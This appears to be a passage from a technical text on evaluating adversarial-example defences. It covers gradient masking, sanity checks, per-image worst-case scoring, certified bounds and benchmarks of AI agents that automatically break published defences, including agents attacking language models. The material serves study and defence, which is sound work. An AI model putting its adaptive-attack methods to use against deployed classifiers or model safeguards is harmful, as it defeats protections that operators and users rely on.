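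The original evaluation of a defence called k-winners-take-all missed its weakness because it included no attack that queried the defended network itself. At each layer, the defence keeps only the largest values and sets the rest to zero. A minute change to the image alters which values survive, so the loss changes abruptly and the gradient is valid only over a tiny distance. The inventors did test adversarial images transferred from other networks. However, Tramèr and colleagues note that transferred attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't refute a claim of 50% accuracy or less. The inventors had claimed 50.0% for their adversarially trained version. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 slightly perturbed copies of the image at each step of their attack, accuracy fell to 0.16%.

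Transferred images are still worth testing, because they don't depend on the defended system's gradient. Carlini and colleagues suggest computing them on a network as similar to the target as possible, such as the same classifier without its defence, and also on an adversarially trained one. For a preprocessing defence, the attack on the bare classifier is the unaware attack. It should never do more damage than the informed attack, but it did with the Hyperprior codec.

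An attack that follows random directions should do worse than one that follows the real gradient. If a tester replaces the gradient with random numbers and accuracy stays the same, the gradient contained no useful information and the attack was only adding noise. Räber and colleagues used this check to show that Hyperprior's gradient was uninformative. A related check is to try at least 10,000 random perturbations on each image, which takes many queries but no gradients. If random noise causes an image to be misclassified and the gradient attack doesn't, the gradient attack has failed on that image.

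Random preprocessing makes several of these comparisons hard to interpret, because gradient and gradient-free attacks may both fail for the same reason. Carlini and colleagues therefore suggest first fixing the random draw and attacking the deterministic system. If the attack still fails, it may well have a fault unrelated to randomness. Once it succeeds, the tester can gradually restore the randomness and see how much it hinders the attack.

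### Planting a weakness

All these checks compare one attack with another, so they can miss a flaw that all the attacks share. Carlini and colleagues also recommend testing a new attack on a model deliberately made easy to fool. The tester then knows that adversarial images exist, so if the attack fails to find them, the attack is faulty.

For a preprocessing defence, the tester can keep the preprocessing and replace the classifier. Suppose the defence is JPEG at quality 50 and the images are greyscale. The new classifier labels an image "bright" if its average pixel value after JPEG is above 128 and "dark" otherwise. The tester chooses images whose average after JPEG is between 121 and 128, so the classifier labels them all "dark".

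Raising every pixel value by 8 raises each block's overall-brightness coefficient by 64. The quantiser for that coefficient is 16, so the rise is exactly four steps and survives rounding. After JPEG, the picture is 8 levels brighter, provided no pixel was already close to white, and the classifier labels it bright. Every test image therefore has an adversarial version at 8/255. If an attack can't find one, its failure against the real classifier is not evidence that the classifier is robust.

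This classifier is much easier to fool than a real one, so fooling it is only a minimum test of an attack. A tester can make the task harder by choosing a rule that depends on finer detail, as long as the change needed to cross the boundary survives the preprocessing. A tester should also remove the defence and check that the attack breaks what remains, because developers often add components to repair a defence's side effects, and one of these may be stopping the attack, as the forgotten crop did in SHIELD.

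### Scoring several attacks together

Reporting results separately for each attack can overstate robust accuracy, and may have done so in the codec retest. Suppose one attack breaks 600 of 1,000 images, another breaks 550, and together they break 750. An attacker who tries both leaves 250 images correctly classified, so robust accuracy is at most 25%, rather than the 40% measured with the stronger attack alone.

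In this example, both attacks break the same 400 images, since 600 + 550 − 750 = 400. The first attack alone breaks another 200 and the second alone another 150. Readers can't work out this overlap from the separate totals. The second attack might break only images that the first also breaks, which would leave 40% of the images unbroken, or the two together might break all 1,000.

The score that Carlini and colleagues recommend takes the worst result for each image before averaging:

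robust accuracy ≤ (1/n) · Σₓ minₐ c(a, x)

Here n is the number of images, and c(a, x) is 1 if the classifier is still right after attack a has altered image x, and 0 if it is wrong. Averaging over the images for each attack and then choosing the lowest average always gives an equal or higher figure. Carlini and colleagues say the two figures are often very close in practice, because the strongest attack usually breaks most of the images that the others do.

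Per-image scoring also lets developers compare two defences tested with different attacks. Without it, a developer may report that defence A is better against one attack and defence B against another, which doesn't help an operator whose attackers can choose either attack.

This score can overstate an attacker's success when the defence is random. Suppose a purifier causes an error on 5% of runs, whatever the attacker does. If the tester runs ten attacks and checks each result once, about 40% of images will fail at least once by chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The tester can avoid this by using one set of random draws to choose the most damaging attack for each image, and a fresh set to score it. The result estimates how often the system misclassifies the attacked image on a single try.

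### How much robustness is enough

Suppose a defence still has 20% accuracy under adaptive attacks with a perturbation size of 8/255. No fixed number separates a good result from a bad one, and researchers judge such figures against at least three standards.

The least demanding comparison is with the same classifier undefended, which usually scores close to zero under attack. Many preprocessing papers, including the one by Liang and colleagues, use it. ME-Net also beats this baseline. When Tramèr and colleagues removed its preprocessing and attacked the classifier alone, they couldn't get accuracy below 10%, which is unusual for a network trained without adversarial images. They concluded that training on masked and reconstructed pictures had probably made the network slightly robust, and that a better attack was unlikely to reduce the full defence's 15% accuracy by much.

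A more demanding standard is to compare the defence with an adversarially trained classifier that has the same budget and similar clean accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues repeatedly make this comparison, and ME-Net and k-winners-take-all failed it. RobustBench provides such classifiers for ImageNet. The best one that Räber and colleagues tested kept about 71% accuracy at 4/255, far more than an ordinary ResNet-50 behind CRDR. People still submit classifiers to RobustBench, so a developer should compare a new defence with the current leaders.

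A comparison of defences has to include clean accuracy because developers can often trade it for robustness. Suppose classifier A scores 90% on clean images and 40% under attack, while B scores 80% and 50%. If a share p of images is adversarial, A classifies (90 − 50p)% of all images correctly and B classifies (80 − 30p)% correctly, so A is more accurate unless more than half of the images are adversarial. But if an error on an adversarial image does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, B is the better choice once more than about 9% of images are adversarial.

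Adversarial training isn't always a practical alternative. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training still withstands adaptive attacks, but that it scales poorly with model size, doesn't carry over to other threat models and lowers clean accuracy. Operators who use a very large model trained by another company may also have no way to retrain it. They might find a preprocessing step that keeps 20% accuracy under attack worth having if the loss of clean accuracy is small, but presenting that step as an advance on adversarial training would still be wrong.

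The strictest standard is a certified bound, a mathematical proof that no permitted change to an image can alter the classifier's label. Proofs give a lower limit on robust accuracy, and attacks give an upper limit. If a developer can prove that 30% of the test images will stay correctly classified under every permitted change, and the best attack leaves 45% correct, robust accuracy lies between 30% and 45%. Better attacks can lower the upper limit, but not below 30% unless the proof contains a mistake.

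Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are available. Two-pass Feature Distillation has one, though only for very small budgets. Carlini and colleagues also point out that such proofs usually cover only a specific set of images. In 2019, the best unproven defences also appeared far more robust than anything researchers could certify. For systems that process both images and text, *Laundering AI Authority* similarly finds no defence that combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

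These standards suit different claims. A developer who offers an addition to an existing classifier that takes little compute needs to beat the undefended classifier, and should say how much the addition reduces clean accuracy. A developer who claims progress in robustness should beat adversarial training. Only a proof supports a claim that no attack within the budget can succeed.

Without a proof, belief in a result has to rest on the quality of the attack. Tramèr and colleagues trust their result for the second version of asymmetrical adversarial training, which uses only the detectors. Their attack reduced its accuracy from 55% to 37%. They think a much lower figure is unlikely, because the defence and the attack are both simple and nothing in the design suggests gradient masking. Using 200 steps and ten random starts lowered accuracy by only about one more point. An unbounded attack on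 a detector also turned pictures into recognisable examples of the detector's class, as researchers had previously seen with other robust networks. Tramèr and colleagues still describe the figure as empirical and leave lowering it as an exercise for readers.

### Who should do the attacking

Researchers know their own defence best and should attack it first, but they have little to gain from breaking it. Even so, Räber and colleagues retested their own recommendation within months, and most of SHIELD's developers helped show that it failed against an informed attacker.

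Inventors can also make mistakes that are hard for them to notice. One of the thirteen defences detects adversarial images partly by counting how many PGD steps it takes to change their label, but its inventors left the sign function out of their own version of PGD. Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious because attacks with two different losses succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time, when the difference is usually a few percentage points, and they found the omission by reading the code. Outsiders can't spot such an omission if a paper describes its attack only as "PGD", which is one reason to publish the code and the trained network.

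Outsiders have a stronger motive than a defence's designers to find its weaknesses, but too few of them try. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that one paper re-evaluated existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones. Much of the work is also tedious. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences they studied as testing them.

AI agents could do more of this work. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark that measures how well language models can break published defences on their own. They searched over 600,000 papers and found 211 with distinct defences and public code. They couldn't get most of the code to run after a few hours of effort, usually because it needed outdated software or lacked instructions. This left 51 working implementations from 46 papers, to which they added 24 tidier versions written as exercises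 for students. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and breaks the defence if it reduces accuracy to less than half of what it was on the unaltered images.

The agents worked through four stages: run the defence, make it differentiable, try a single FGSM step, then extend that to PGD. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model, the agent completed these stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 real implementations in the first version of the paper. Preprocessing caused much of the trouble, because many defences alter the image with complicated code that the agent couldn't convert into a usable form, and others contain a step with no obvious differentiable substitute. In one case the agent invented a gradient that returned the sum of the input pixels, which contains no information about the classifier. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent never found the right remedy.

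By July 2025, the published version by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that a combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercises. The best single model it reports, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the real defences. These models are now more than a year old, and newer ones would probably do better. In *Claudini* (2026), agents attacking language models developed methods that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, although this doesn't show how well agents would handle a JPEG encoder or a diffusion purifier.

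Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no automated tool, however sophisticated, could test robustness comprehensively. Two of them, Carlini and Tramèr, later helped build *AutoAdvExBench*. The positions are compatible because the 2020 statement referred to tools such as AutoAttack, which run the same procedure on every defence. An agent can read the code, form a theory about why an attack failed and write a new attack. If it does this well, its attack is adaptive in the same sense as a person's.

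For now, an agent's success is much more informative than its failure. If it produces images within the budget that the real system mislabels, anyone can check them, however the agent found them. Its failure may be only weak evidence that a defence works. Suppose that 90 of 100 new defences are breakable and an agent breaks 37 of them. Of the 63 that survive, 53 are still breakable, so the chance that a defence is breakable falls only from 90% to 84% when it survives the agent. If the agent broke 80 instead, half of the 20 survivors would be breakable.

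Running an agent against a defence is cheap enough to do before publishing. In the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the language models cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, not counting the graphics card. A developer could publish the agent's attempts with the code, so that an outsider can see which obstacles stopped it and start from there.
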